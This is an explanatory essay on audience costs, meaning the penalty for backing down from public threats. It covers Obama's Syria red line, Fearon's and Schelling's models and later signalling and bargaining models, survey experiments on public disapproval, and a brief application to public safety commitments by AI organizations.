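# Audience Costs of Backing Down: From International Crises to AI Safety Organizations

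## What audience costs are and when they can arise

An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat or promise and not carrying it out, beyond anything the leader loses in the dispute itself. The political scientist James Fearon brought the idea to prominence in 1994 to explain how governments can make their threats believable to one another despite having strong reasons to bluff. Scholars have debated since then whether the penalty is large enough to matter. The debate is also relevant to organizations that may later want to abandon their public positions, including AI companies and the groups that campaign about AI.

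### A red line in Syria

At an unscheduled news conference on 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil conflict, President Barack Obama warned for the first time that Syria's use or movement of chemical or biological weapons would be a "red line" for American military intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012). Borghard and Snyder's *Evading Invasion* quotes him as saying that the line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and that crossing it would bring "enormous consequences".

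That December the press reported that Syrian forces were moving their chemical weapons and preparing some of them for the battlefield. Obama warned Syria a second time, but only against using the weapons. His spokesman said that "moving around" had meant letting groups such as Hezbollah get hold of them.

According to Harvey's *Fighting for Credibility*, the United States failed to respond to eleven chemical attacks by the Syrian military before August 2013. On 21 August, Syrian forces attacked rebel strongholds in Ghouta, east of Damascus, with the nerve gas sarin, killing 1,400 people by Harvey's count. Obama declared that he intended limited airstrikes, and in early September he told the public that the credibility of America and of Congress was at stake, according to the law review essay *Credibility and War Powers* (2014). He could either enter a war that most Americans did not want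 or publicly fail to enforce his own warning. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (2013) told a House committee that it would have been better never to have issued the warning, but that backing down was still the least bad option despite its drawbacks. A Russian proposal that President Bashar al-Assad hand over his chemical weapons gave Obama a way out, and he did not carry out the strikes.

Political scientists use the term crisis bargaining for a contest in which two governments want incompatible things, both would rather settle than fight, and each uses threats and military movements to get a better settlement. The outcome depends heavily on each government's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept the losses that come with standing firm. A government knows its own resolve but can only guess at its opponent's. A threat's credibility is how likely the opponent thinks the government is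 to carry it out.

A government with little resolve gains from sounding resolute. Any government can say "We will strike" whether or not it means it, so the listener learns very little from the words alone. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, states the usual remedy: the resolved party does something so costly that an unresolved one would be unlikely to copy it. Borghard and Snyder suggest that in the autumn of 2012 Assad may have missed the message, doubted that Obama would follow through, or thought that giving way would hurt his regime more than defiance. Only the second is a failure of credibility, and an observer in Washington could not easily have told which explanation was right.

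### Giving up the freedom to retreat

Well before Fearon wrote, the economist Thomas Schelling worked out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how a mere declaration might become costly. The essay, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), rests on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, but not the book itself.

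In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. A buyer who swears that he will not go above $16,000 convinces nobody, because he would still come out $1,000 ahead at $19,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, his gain on the house would be less than $4,000, so the forfeit would leave him more than $1,000 worse off than if he had walked away. He now has no reason to go higher, and a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller accepts, the buyer never pays the forfeit.

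The forfeit commits the buyer only if it is large enough. If he had staked only $500, he would have paid $19,000 for the house, lost the $500 and still been ahead.

Few negotiators can place such bets, but Schelling saw that a negotiator can stake his reputation instead. A buyer can announce his limit so firmly that exceeding it would ruin his standing with everyone who heard him. Union officials do something similar when they persuade their members that accepting less than $2 an hour would be a sign of incompetence, and then face a management that hoped to settle at $1.60. National representatives do it when they stir up public opinion that will forgive no concession. The audience must know both the opening position and the final result, because otherwise it can't tell whether the negotiator backed down.

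Schelling also described how such commitments can fail. The other side can pay the holder of the bet to release the buyer, though this is harder when the buyer has bet with many people. A national electorate must be among the hardest counterparties to buy out, but a leader can try to persuade it that he never lost the bet, as Obama's spokesman did in December 2012. Both sides may also bind themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines two bargainers whose binding letters cross in the post, leaving each committed to a price that the other cannot accept.

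Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, turned the idea into a formal model in which the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation continues. In the standard version, which *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* summarizes, leaders foresee the penalty, so only those who place a high value on fighting start a crisis, and their opponents can correctly infer that they do.

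### The same outcome by two paths

An audience cost is a difference, and most confusion about it comes from losing sight of the second term. Take the outcome in Syria as fixed: Assad uses sarin and the United States does not strike. On one path Obama never mentions a red line. On the other he draws one and then holds back. The audience cost is the amount by which the second path leaves him worse off with his audience than the first:

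*audience cost = standing after conceding without a threat − standing after threatening and then conceding*

Suppose a president's approval starts at 50 per cent and would fall to 45 if he stayed silent and did nothing, but to 41 if he made a threat and then did nothing. The audience cost of the empty threat is four points rather than the full nine, because he would have lost the other five through inaction anyway.

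*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) quotes a passage in which Fearon separates two kinds of cost for a leader who backs down. The first is the domestic and international cost of conceding the issue at stake, which is the same whenever the leader concedes and however far the crisis has escalated. The second is any cost that the crisis itself adds. Audience costs are of this second kind, as are the physical costs of the crisis and the risk that it leads to war by accident or pre-emption. In the Syrian case, the harm from leaving Assad's use of gas unpunished is a cost of conceding, because it would have occurred even without a red line.

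Some writers instead compare a leader who retreats with one who fights. That comparison mixes the audience's view of leaders who break their word with its view of war, so a popular retreat can seem to carry no audience cost.

Even when calculated with the correct subtraction, an audience cost includes two kinds of disapproval. An inconsistency cost is disapproval of a leader's failure to do what they said, regardless of one's view of the policy. A voter who opposed intervening in Syria but dislikes presidents who break their word would impose it. A belligerence cost is disapproval of the threat itself, whether or not the leader carries it out. A voter who thought Obama's red line was reckless when he drew it would impose this cost. Policy disagreement is not part of the audience cost, because a hawk who wanted Assad bombed from the start would have been just as angry if Obama had made no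 threat.

A general reputation for weakness needs the same care. RUSI's *Syria and Obama's 'Credibility Spiral'* makes two separate claims, that the president would look irresolute if he failed to act and that the perception of resolve is a key part of American hegemony. A dominant power that ignores a gas attack may look weak even if its president has never mentioned such attacks. Snyder and Borghard cite a later remark by Schelling about chicken, the game in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling observed that someone who is publicly dared to play and declines has already played and lost. Snyder and Borghard conclude that much of what leaders fear from backing down is this kind of loss, which owes little to any explicit threat. If they are right, a leader who makes a threat and backs down suffers only slightly more damage than one who never made the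 threat, even when the total damage is large.

Fearon answered them during the Syrian crisis, in The Monkey Cage's *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013). He thought they had wrongly treated public support for a retreat as proof that the retreat cost nothing. In his view, the right test is whether a leader who backed down would prefer never to have made the threat. He judged that Obama probably did regret the red line, and had in any case already suffered some political damage at home. Fearon is right about the logic, because Biddle's testimony shows that a person can favor retreat and still consider it costly. But outsiders have to guess whether a leader privately regrets a threat, and the leader may regret it for reasons other than the broken word. The test also compares what happened with what would have happened without the threat. Researchers have to construct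 the second case, and much of the dispute over the size of audience costs is about how to do so.

### What an audience needs in order to punish

Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage here, because elected leaders cannot control how voters respond. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, examined whether the mechanism requires elections. She names three conditions for it to work, which many dictatorships meet.

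The audience must be able and willing to coordinate against the leader. Weeks compares the problem to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together but get nothing if they try alone. A minister who moves against a dictator alone may go to prison, so each waits until he can trust the others to join him. Control of the secret police therefore affects whether officials can act together. The plotters who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, which did not answer to him alone. It also helped that their careers did not depend on his, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo and put relatives in high office. Officials in that position have little chance of removing a leader and much to lose if he falls.

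The audience must also think worse of backing down after a threat than of conceding without one. Weeks offers two reasons why people might feel this way. First, after a failed bluff, a leader bargains from a weaker position next time, so the country gains by replacing him. This applies even to people who agreed with the retreat. Second, a failed bluff may reveal general incompetence. She sees no reason why generals or party officials should care less about either problem than voters do.

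Lastly, outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible. They need a fair idea of who could remove the leader, but they don't need opinion polls. In the early 1960s, for example, Western newspapers reported openly that Khrushchev's hold on power was insecure. The possibility of punishment is harder to see in new democracies and unstable regimes, because nobody yet knows whether the official rules are followed in practice. Consistent with this, Weeks's statistical test found no significant democratic advantage over most kinds of autocracy.

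Visibility has a different role from the other two conditions. A leader whose colleagues would quietly remove him for backing down has good reason to stand firm even if no foreigner knows about the threat, but a hidden threat can't convince a foreign opponent that he will. Similarly, an organization may face a penalty that deters it from retreating but doesn't persuade its opponent.

### AI organizations and their audiences

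AI companies, advocacy groups and funders also make public commitments, and some later want to change course. The question is whether they are then penalized more than if they had reached the same position without the earlier commitment, and whether the prospect of that penalty stops them from changing their minds. A company's audiences are its customers, staff, investors and business partners, the governments that regulate it or buy from it, and its critics. An advocacy group's audiences are its donors, members, staff, allied groups and the lawmakers it hopes to persuade. A funder's audiences are the people whose money it gives away, the organizations that depend on its grants, its own staff and other funders. AI companies have made many of their commitments in safety frameworks, published documents in which developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models set out which dangerous capabilities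 they will test for and what precautions they will take if they find them.

Researchers have already applied part of the theory to AI. A 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classes public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as "tying hands", the term for a signal that carries a cost only if the sender later backs down. The brief doesn't show that anyone would impose that cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a related case, a promise by the United States government not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals. They question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. They also point out that the penalty would have to exceed what an aggressive government expected to win, which could be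 enormous. The $500 bet has the same problem on a much smaller scale. A company's promise differs in that some of its audiences, such as customers and staff, may be the people it was meant to reassure.

People also hold on to old positions for reasons other than fear of punishment. The director of an advocacy group who has spent five years arguing for a policy may keep defending it, even if no donor threatens her, because dropping it would mean admitting to herself that she had wasted those years. The two motives can produce the same behavior, and she may not know which one is driving her. Schelling's point about publicity offers one way to separate them. If she had reached her view in private and told no one, no audience could punish her for abandoning it, but she would still want to have been right.

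## Game theory: how the price of retreat makes a threat believable

The buyer in Schelling's example staked a fixed sum before the haggling began, but the stake in Fearon's model keeps growing. Fearon described the model as a political war of attrition, a game in which two rivals hold out while their losses mount and the one who lasts longer wins the prize.

### A war of attrition

Two governments want something that only one can have. At every moment, each can quit, attack or escalate (which here includes holding out). The game ends when either quits or attacks.

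*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the game with three quantities. A government whose opponent quits gets the prize, worth *v*. If either side attacks, each government incurs *w*, the net cost of war, which is its expected losses from fighting minus its expected gains. A government that quits after *t* days gets no prize and incurs an audience cost of *c × t*, where *c* is the daily rate at which that cost grows. A government that quits at the very start loses only the prize, so *c × t* covers only the extra penalty for having made a stand.

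The penalty's steady growth is a simplification, but it matters that the penalty grows at all. According to Özyurt, it grows because a leader who keeps to a hard line gradually persuades people at home and abroad that he means it, and so has more to lose if he retreats later.

The growing penalty for quitting, *c × t*, equals the cost of war, *w*, on day *t = w/c*. From then on the government is in lock-in, meaning it would rather fight than retreat, even if it would have preferred to retreat a week earlier.

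Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each side and war would cost each side 6. Side 1 has an attentive public and a free press, and its audience costs grow by 3 a day, while Side 2's grow by 1.

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1's cost of quitting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Side 2's cost of quitting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of war to either side | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Side 1 locks in on day 2 and side 2 on day 6. If both governments know all these numbers, the crisis ends immediately. On day 2, side 2 would face an opponent that would sooner attack than back down, so it would quit and lose 2 rather than fight and lose 6. Side 1 can foresee this, so it has no reason to give up on day 1 when holding out for one more day wins the prize. Side 2 can also foresee that it will lose and that waiting would only add to its losses, so it quits at the start. Side 1 gets 10, side 2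 gets nothing, and neither incurs any audience cost.

The size of the prize does not affect this reasoning. Side 2 would quit immediately even if it valued the prize at 100, because side 1 will never quit. Fearon's own result is similar but more general. Once a crisis has begun, the military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect on who backs down, because governments already took them into account when deciding whether to enter the crisis.

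In Fearon's full model, each government knows its own cost of war, *w*, but only the range in which the other's lies. Suppose that range is 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and keep the other numbers as they were. The last day on which either side might back down is then about day 2.6. By that day the audience cost has reached 7.9 for side 1 and 2.6 for side 2, and each side quits beforehand only if war would cost it more than its own audience cost. The chance of never quitting is therefore 79 per cent for side 1 and 26 per cent for side 2, and side 2 gives up at the very start slightly more than half the time.

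A government that has not backed down by the end of the contest has shown that it prefers war to bearing its audience cost, which a statement alone could not show. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage.

### When the opponent may be stubborn anyway

That advantage depends on why a government refuses to quit. In Fearon's model, it refuses because war would hurt it less than the audience cost it has built up, and faster-growing audience costs put more governments in that position. Özyurt's variant adds governments that refuse for other reasons, such as a leader's conviction that politicians at home would never ratify a concession. Özyurt calls such a government resolved and assumes that it keeps escalating whatever happens. Any other government is flexible, meaning that it will quit if that is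 in its interest but may first imitate a resolved one. Each government begins with the same probability *z* of being resolved and knows its own type but not the other's.

If *z* is above zero, side 2 no longer quits with certainty on day 0. A flexible government now has a reason to hold out for a while, since its opponent might mistake it for a resolved one. Both sides quit at random times, at rates that follow from a simple balance.

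Take side 1 as it wonders whether to wait a little longer. Waiting adds 3 a day to the penalty it will pay if it eventually quits. But if side 2 quits in the meantime, side 1 wins the prize and escapes the penalty it has already run up, a gain of 10 + 3*t*. If side 2 were quitting very often, side 1 would never give up, and if side 2 were hardly ever quitting, side 1 would give up immediately. Side 1 is willing to do either only when side 2 quits at a rate of 3/(10 + 3*t*) a day. In general, side *i* quits at the rate

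*c<sub>j</sub> / (v + t c<sub>j</sub>)*

where *c<sub>j</sub>* belongs to its opponent. At the start side 2 quits at a rate of 0.30 a day and side 1 at 0.10. By day 2 the rates have fallen to about 0.19 and 0.08.

Side 2 is still more likely to back down on any given day, as in Fearon's model. But when a government that was expected to back down quickly has not done so, its opponent has good reason to suspect that it never will. Side 2 therefore builds a reputation for resolve about three times as fast as side 1.

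The outcome depends on whether side 1 locks in before it becomes certain that side 2 is resolved. If *z* is 0.2, side 2 would have to hold out for 13 days to convince side 1 fully, but side 1 locks in on day 2. Side 2 therefore concedes at the outset with a probability of 68 per cent. If *z* is 0.7, side 2 needs only about a day and a half, which is less time than side 1 needs to lock in. Side 1 then concedes at the outset with a probability of 20 per cent, and a flexible side 1 gains nothing from the crisis on average.

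Özyurt proves that the side with faster-growing audience costs has the advantage only if *v/w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*). With a prize of 10 and a war cost of 6, *z* must be below 0.625. The reversal is therefore hard to get, because each government must begin by thinking its opponent more likely than not to be immovable. With a smaller prize of 2, a *z* of just over 0.25 would be enough for the reversal.

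Özyurt suggests that this may be why leaders use public threats selectively. President George H. W. Bush threatened Saddam Hussein explicitly over Kuwait in 1990, but he and Bill Clinton were vague about Bosnia. Britain gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falkland Islands in 1982 but had made only very mild threats to Iran during the Abadan crisis of 1951. These cases fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that leaders make fewer threats over things they care less about.

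The disadvantage comes from how fast the penalty grows. Suppose a government also faces a fixed penalty from the moment the crisis begins. If the two sides' costs grow equally fast, the side with the larger fixed penalty has the advantage, whatever the values of *v*, *w* and *z*. A leader would therefore do best to risk a great deal in a single opening statement, after which delay adds little to the penalty.

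### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can also try to prove its resolve by paying a price immediately. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this sinking costs and contrasts it with tying hands, where only a leader who backs down pays. Moving troops is his example of a sunk cost. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops in the eastern part of the alliance under its command, and its secretary general said that this was meant to send Moscow a clear message. The alliance had to bear the expense whether or not Russia ever attacked. (Troops can also fight, of course, so a real deployment is seldom purely a signal.)

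*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in a single model, whose payoffs are multiplied by 100 here. A defender holds something that a challenger may try to seize. It is worth 300 to a resolved defender and 80 to an unresolved one. Either defender would win a war with a probability of 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 150. The resolved defender will fight, because it expects 0.6 × 300 − 150 = 30 from fighting and zero from giving up the prize. The unresolved defender expects 0.6 × 80 − 150 = −102 from fighting, so it would rather give up the prize. The challenger can't tell which type it faces. Suppose that 40 per cent of challengers would leave alone a defender who was sure to fight, while the other 60 per cent want the prize so badly that they would attack anyway.

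An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would keep the prize 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32. If the resolved defender relies on sunk costs, it has to spend 32, because the unresolved defender would copy it if it spent less, and it loses the 32 even if no challenger appears.

If it ties its hands instead, a bluffer is penalized only when someone calls the bluff, which happens 60 per cent of the time. To cancel a gain of 32, the penalty must be at least 32/0.6, or about 53. This is larger than the sunk cost, but nobody ever incurs it, because the unresolved defender makes no threat and the resolved one fights if attacked. This is why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands. In his equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

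He also found that tying hands carries a greater risk of war. To see why, suppose that two-thirds of challengers in the example are open to deterrence instead of 40 per cent. Passing for resolved is now worth 53, and a bluffer gets caught only a third of the time, so the penalty for backing down would have to reach 160 to discourage bluffing. But at 102, backing down is already as bad for the unresolved defender as fighting. A defender who can create a penalty that large will do so deliberately, because it then keeps the prize two-thirds of the time, fights a war it would prefer to avoid the other third, and still comes out about 19 ahead on average.

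In the first example the audience cost reveals which defenders are resolved, while in the second it makes an unresolved defender resolved. The threat deters the same challengers in both examples. But in the second, if a challenger that cannot be deterred attacks, the result is a war that would not have happened had the defender remained free to retreat.

### When the penalty is too small to stop bluffing

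Both mechanisms need a large penalty, and many scholars doubt that leaders can often create one. Suppose that in the second example the audience would never impose more than 60, and that half of all defenders are resolved. The resolved ones make the strongest threat they can. A penalty of 60 is too small to make an unresolved defender fight or to stop it from ever bluffing, and in equilibrium it bluffs about 22 per cent of the time. Challengers know this, so only 43 per cent of them stay away from a defender that has made a threat, compared with 67 per cent when the threat was fully believable. Some of the others attack a resolved defender, hoping it is bluffing, and end up in a war that neither side wanted.

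With a maximum penalty of 10, every unresolved defender bluffs, so the threat carries no information and only 19 per cent of challengers stay away. Raising the penalty from 10 to 15 would leave the defender slightly worse off, because all unresolved defenders would still bluff and those who were caught would face a larger penalty. In this range, a leader would be better off with a more forgiving public. Sawada and colleagues find that weak audience costs always produce a higher probability of war than sunk costs do, since sunk costs can still separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones.

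Another proposed solution is for a government in this position to commit itself to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which costly action the government will take in each case. The government can still fight or retreat when challenged, and gives up only its freedom to choose the signal.

The rule makes signalling much cheaper. Without it, the resolved defender in the second example has to spend 53 to deter imitators. Under the rule, an unresolved defender can't imitate a resolved one, so the two kinds only need to act visibly differently, and the smallest available expense is enough. Suppose that expense is 10 and 80 per cent of defenders are resolved. The cheapest arrangement is for the unresolved defender, the rarer kind, to spend 10 and the resolved one to spend nothing. The average cost then falls from about 43 to 2. Sawada and colleagues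 call this a reversal of meaning, because spending money has become a sign of weakness.

A defender that learns it is unresolved is supposed to take a loss of 10 to announce that it will not fight, but it would much prefer to do nothing and pass for resolved. The scheme works only if foreign governments can see that something prevents this. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems, and point to the American system of military alert levels, which attaches prearranged and visible measures to each level of threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviets would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and that staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. His remarks show that alerts use up resources and that opponents watch them. But he was discussing whether to change the level, and the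 proposal would remove that discretion.

### Bargaining over a prize that can be divided

In all of these models, one side gets everything. Most real disputes allow compromise, and *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) shows that the possibility of compromise changes the effect of a public commitment.

In a simple example, two governments divide a territory of 100 square miles. One holds most of the land, and the other is dissatisfied and wants a larger share. The dissatisfied government may be a weak type that prefers any share above 20 square miles to war, or a strong type that insists on 40. For the government with most of the land, war would be worth 40 square miles. It can offer 40, which either type will accept, and keep 60. Or it can offer 20, which leaves it with 80 if it faces the weak type and leads to war if it faces the strong one. The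 low offer is better on average if the government thinks the chance of facing the strong type is below one half. If it puts that chance at 40 per cent, it makes the low offer and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

The strong type can't prevent this war by publicly committing to a high demand. If the other government would meet that demand, the weak type would make the same commitment to get the same offer. To set itself apart, the strong type has to commit to more than 60 square miles, which is more than the other government would ever give up to avoid a war. That commitment reveals its resolve, but the two governments fight anyway.

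A more modest commitment can prevent the war without revealing which type a government is. Suppose that both types publicly demand 30 square miles, and that the penalty for accepting less is big enough to make the weak type hold out for 30. The strong type already wanted 40, so nothing changes for it. The low offer now has to be 30, which would leave the other government with 70 instead of 80. Offering 30 is therefore worth the risk of war only if the chance of facing the strong type is below one third. Because both types make the same demand, the other government still puts that chance at 40 per cent, so it offers 40 square miles and there is no war.

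Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, extended this argument to small penalties. They found that audience costs can make war less likely even when they are too weak to commit anyone to fight, again through bargaining leverage. Sawada and colleagues found that weak audience costs mean more war, but they addressed a different question. They compared weak audience costs with sunk costs, in a dispute where the challenger either attacks or backs down. Tarar and Leventoğlu's model allows intermediate settlements, and a small penalty can change which of them the other side offers. Their result is more relevant to disputes over territory or money, and Sawada and colleagues' result to disputes in which there is nothing to split.

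Leventoğlu and Tarar showed in 2005 that public demands can trap two negotiators in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by making a demand whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made one. Suppose two negotiators are dividing 100. If neither makes a public demand, they split it equally. If only one publicly demands 60, she gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both demand 60, they still have to settle at 50 each, and each loses 8 in audience costs for falling short, which leaves each with 42.

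| | Second negotiator stays quiet | Second negotiator demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First negotiator stays quiet | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First negotiator demands 60 | 60, 40 | 42, 42 |

Each side does better by making a public demand. It gets 60 rather than 50 if the other stays quiet, and 42 rather than 40 if the other makes a demand too. So both make demands and get 42, when each would have got 50 if both had stayed quiet. Both would gain from negotiating in secret, where neither has an audience.

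*Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) explains that public commitments can give a government leverage even when neither side has private information, because each commitment raises the smallest share that the government will accept instead of war. If both governments raise their minimum far enough, no division of the territory satisfies both, and they may fight although each knows exactly what the other wants. Schelling's two bargainers whose binding letters crossed in the post had the same problem.

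### Why would an audience punish a retreat?

We have assumed so far that voters penalize a leader who backs down, but it isn't obvious why they would choose to. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised this problem in 1999 with a comparison to poker, where everyone knows that bluffing is sometimes the right play. A sensible voter may have no reason to punish a leader who bluffed sensibly and got caught.

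One answer is that voters learn something about the leader. *The accountability of politicians in international crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay 2022) describes models by Alastair Smith (1998) and Branislav Slantchev (2006) in which rational voters use a leader's conduct in a crisis to judge his quality. In Smith's model a retreat suggests incompetence, so voters who replace the leader are thinking about future performance and needn't care about broken promises. Slantchev and other scholars point out that the mechanism works less well when leaders can manage what the public hears about a crisis. Voters who judge by results have little reason to punish a leader who can pass off a retreat as a success.

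Another answer is that voters benefit from being known to punish leaders who back down. Fearon compared a leader to an employee and suggested that citizens who could write the leader's wage contract would want it to penalize escalating and then backing down. Ashworth and Ramsay worked out the best such contract. In their model, a leader privately learns how likely his country is to win a war and decides whether to start a crisis by demanding more territory. The foreign government then either goes to war or offers a new division of the territory, which the leader accepts or rejects by fighting. The leader suffers less from war than ordinary citizens do, so he is too willing to fight. Citizens can influence him only by setting how likely he is to keep his job after each outcome.

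Their formulas produce the following contracts when the two countries each start with half the territory and the leader feels half of his citizens' war costs. If the leader stays out of trouble, he has a 90 per cent chance of keeping his job. War costs are given as a share of the whole territory.

| War costs (home, foreign) | Leader stays out | Leader starts a crisis and settles | Leader starts a crisis and fights |
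|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 90% | 70% | 65% |
| 40%, 30% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

In both rows a leader who starts a crisis and settles does worse than one who never started it, and Ashworth and Ramsay prove that this always holds. If settling carried no penalty, leaders with poor chances in a war would also start crises to collect a concession. The foreign government would realize that many of its challengers were weak and would offer less. The penalty deters these weak leaders. With the numbers in the table, a leader starts a crisis only when he has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The foreign government can then infer that a leader who makes a demand is probably strong, so it makes a better offer.

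This deals with Schultz's objection fairly well. The best contract penalizes leaders who make a demand and then settle. The penalty never eliminates bluffing, but it keeps bluffs rare enough that demands are worth taking seriously.

Whether citizens should also punish a leader more for settling than for fighting depends on how destructive war would be. If war would do little damage, they mainly need to restrain a leader who is too willing to fight, so they treat him better if he settles. If war would be very destructive, they make settling the worst choice for him. The foreign government then has to make an offer so generous that even the most confident leader accepts it, and no war takes place. An observer can't tell from either contract whether the citizens are hawks or doves. Even citizens who would have preferred to keep the status quo may do best by punishing settlement, because it brings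 more generous offers.

Two features of the model limit how far it explains real audience costs. First, a leader who "backs down" in it still gains territory. He starts with 50 per cent and settles for 70 per cent in the first row of the table and 90 per cent in the second. When Obama left his threat of airstrikes unfulfilled, his only gain was the deal over chemical weapons that Russia proposed. Second, Ashworth and Ramsay assume that the citizens will stick to their contract, but don't show why they would. Once the leader has gained the extra territory, the citizens have no further reason to dismiss him. Smith's voters do have a reason, because they expect to be better off with somebody else.

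Leventoğlu and Tarar's work on public demands gives a related answer, that voters punish retreat to give their leader leverage in negotiations. This answer requires the same kind of discipline from voters.

Ashworth and Ramsay also consider citizens who can see the exact terms of a settlement. These citizens can do better still by threatening to punish a leader who accepts less than the most that the foreign government would give. The leader then refuses anything less, and the foreign government makes the full offer, which he accepts. The threat shapes the whole negotiation, but voters never have to carry it out. The historical record would therefore contain no leaders punished in this way, just as it would if voters had never cared.

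## Survey experiments: how the public judges leaders who back down

Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down will avoid doing it, so the heaviest penalties seldom occur. Political scientists call this the selection problem. Suppose a president faces ten crises, and backing down would lower his approval by 20 points in five of them and by 2 points in the other five. If he can tell which are which, he backs down only in the crises where he would lose 2 points. Anyone who studied his actual retreats would find an average loss of 2 points, although the average would be 11 if he backed down in all ten.

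A survey experiment avoids the problem because the researcher, not the leader, decides when the leader backs down. The researcher writes two versions of a vignette, a short story about a crisis. In one, the president makes a threat and then backs down, and in the other he never makes the threat. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one version to read. With enough respondents, the two groups will closely resemble each other in age, party and attitude to war, so a large difference in how they rate the president almost certainly comes from the difference between the stories.

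In the example, an experiment covering all ten crises would produce the 11-point figure. Because that figure includes crises in which no sensible president would have backed down, it is a better guide to what leaders have to fear from backing down than to what those who do back down suffer.

### The first experiment

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind. In a 2004 survey, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out. In the other, he said that the American military would push the invader out if the attack continued. In both versions, the invasion continued and the president sent no troops. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher among people who had read about the threat, with a 95 per cent confidence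 interval of 10 to 22 points.

To check that the result did not depend on one type of crisis, he also randomly varied whether the invader was a democracy, why it had attacked, how strong it was and whether American interests were at stake. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on governments.

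Another 1,036 respondents read versions in which the president escalated to different degrees before backing down. The penalty ranged from 16 to 32 points and was larger when he withdrew after American forces had begun to fight. But a president who made a threat and displayed force was penalized no more than one who only made a threat. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, which depends on the penalty for retreat continuing to rise before any fighting starts.

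The 16-point difference may also overstate how much worse an empty threat is than silence. The president in the comparison group announced that the country would stay out and then kept his word, and respondents may have given him some credit for that.

### Punishing the broken word or punishing the threat

Tomz asked people who disapproved to explain why. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 per cent of them objected to the president's saying one thing and doing another, or 61 per cent excluding those who thought he had misread the situation through incompetence. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority thought that leaders should be honest. But people are not always good judges of their own motives, and later researchers tried to separate the motives by changing the scenario.

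Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that the penalty for making a threat and then backing down combines an inconsistency cost for breaking one's word with a belligerence cost for making the threat. They designed an experiment to measure the two separately. If both exist, the penalty for inconsistency alone is smaller than Tomz's 16 points.

Studying leaders who break a promise of peace is another way to isolate inconsistency. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but before the end of June 1861 he had convened his war council to authorize an attack on Confederate forces in Virginia. If people dislike inconsistency as such, they should punish this kind of reversal too.

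Levy and colleagues tested the idea in the summer of 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The crisis was again an invasion of a neighboring country. The president either threatened to intervene or promised to stay out, and then either sent troops or didn't. The table shows the percentage of respondents who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

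| | President sends no troops | President sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| He does what he said he would | 51% | 53% |
| He does the opposite | 29% | 41% |

The leader lost 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 for backing in, which means entering a war after promising to stay out. The margins of error are wide (16 to 30 points for backing out and 4 to 19 for backing in), but the difference between the two penalties is statistically significant.

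These four figures can be used to divide the penalty roughly into a belligerence cost and an inconsistency cost. A president who backs out has threatened war and broken his word, so the 22 points are the sum of the two costs. A president who backs in has broken his word but never made a threat, so he incurs only the inconsistency cost. The table compares him with a president who made a threat and kept it, who incurs only the belligerence cost. The 12 points are therefore the inconsistency cost minus the belligerence cost. If each cost is the same size in both situations, inconsistency accounts for 17 points and belligerence for 5.

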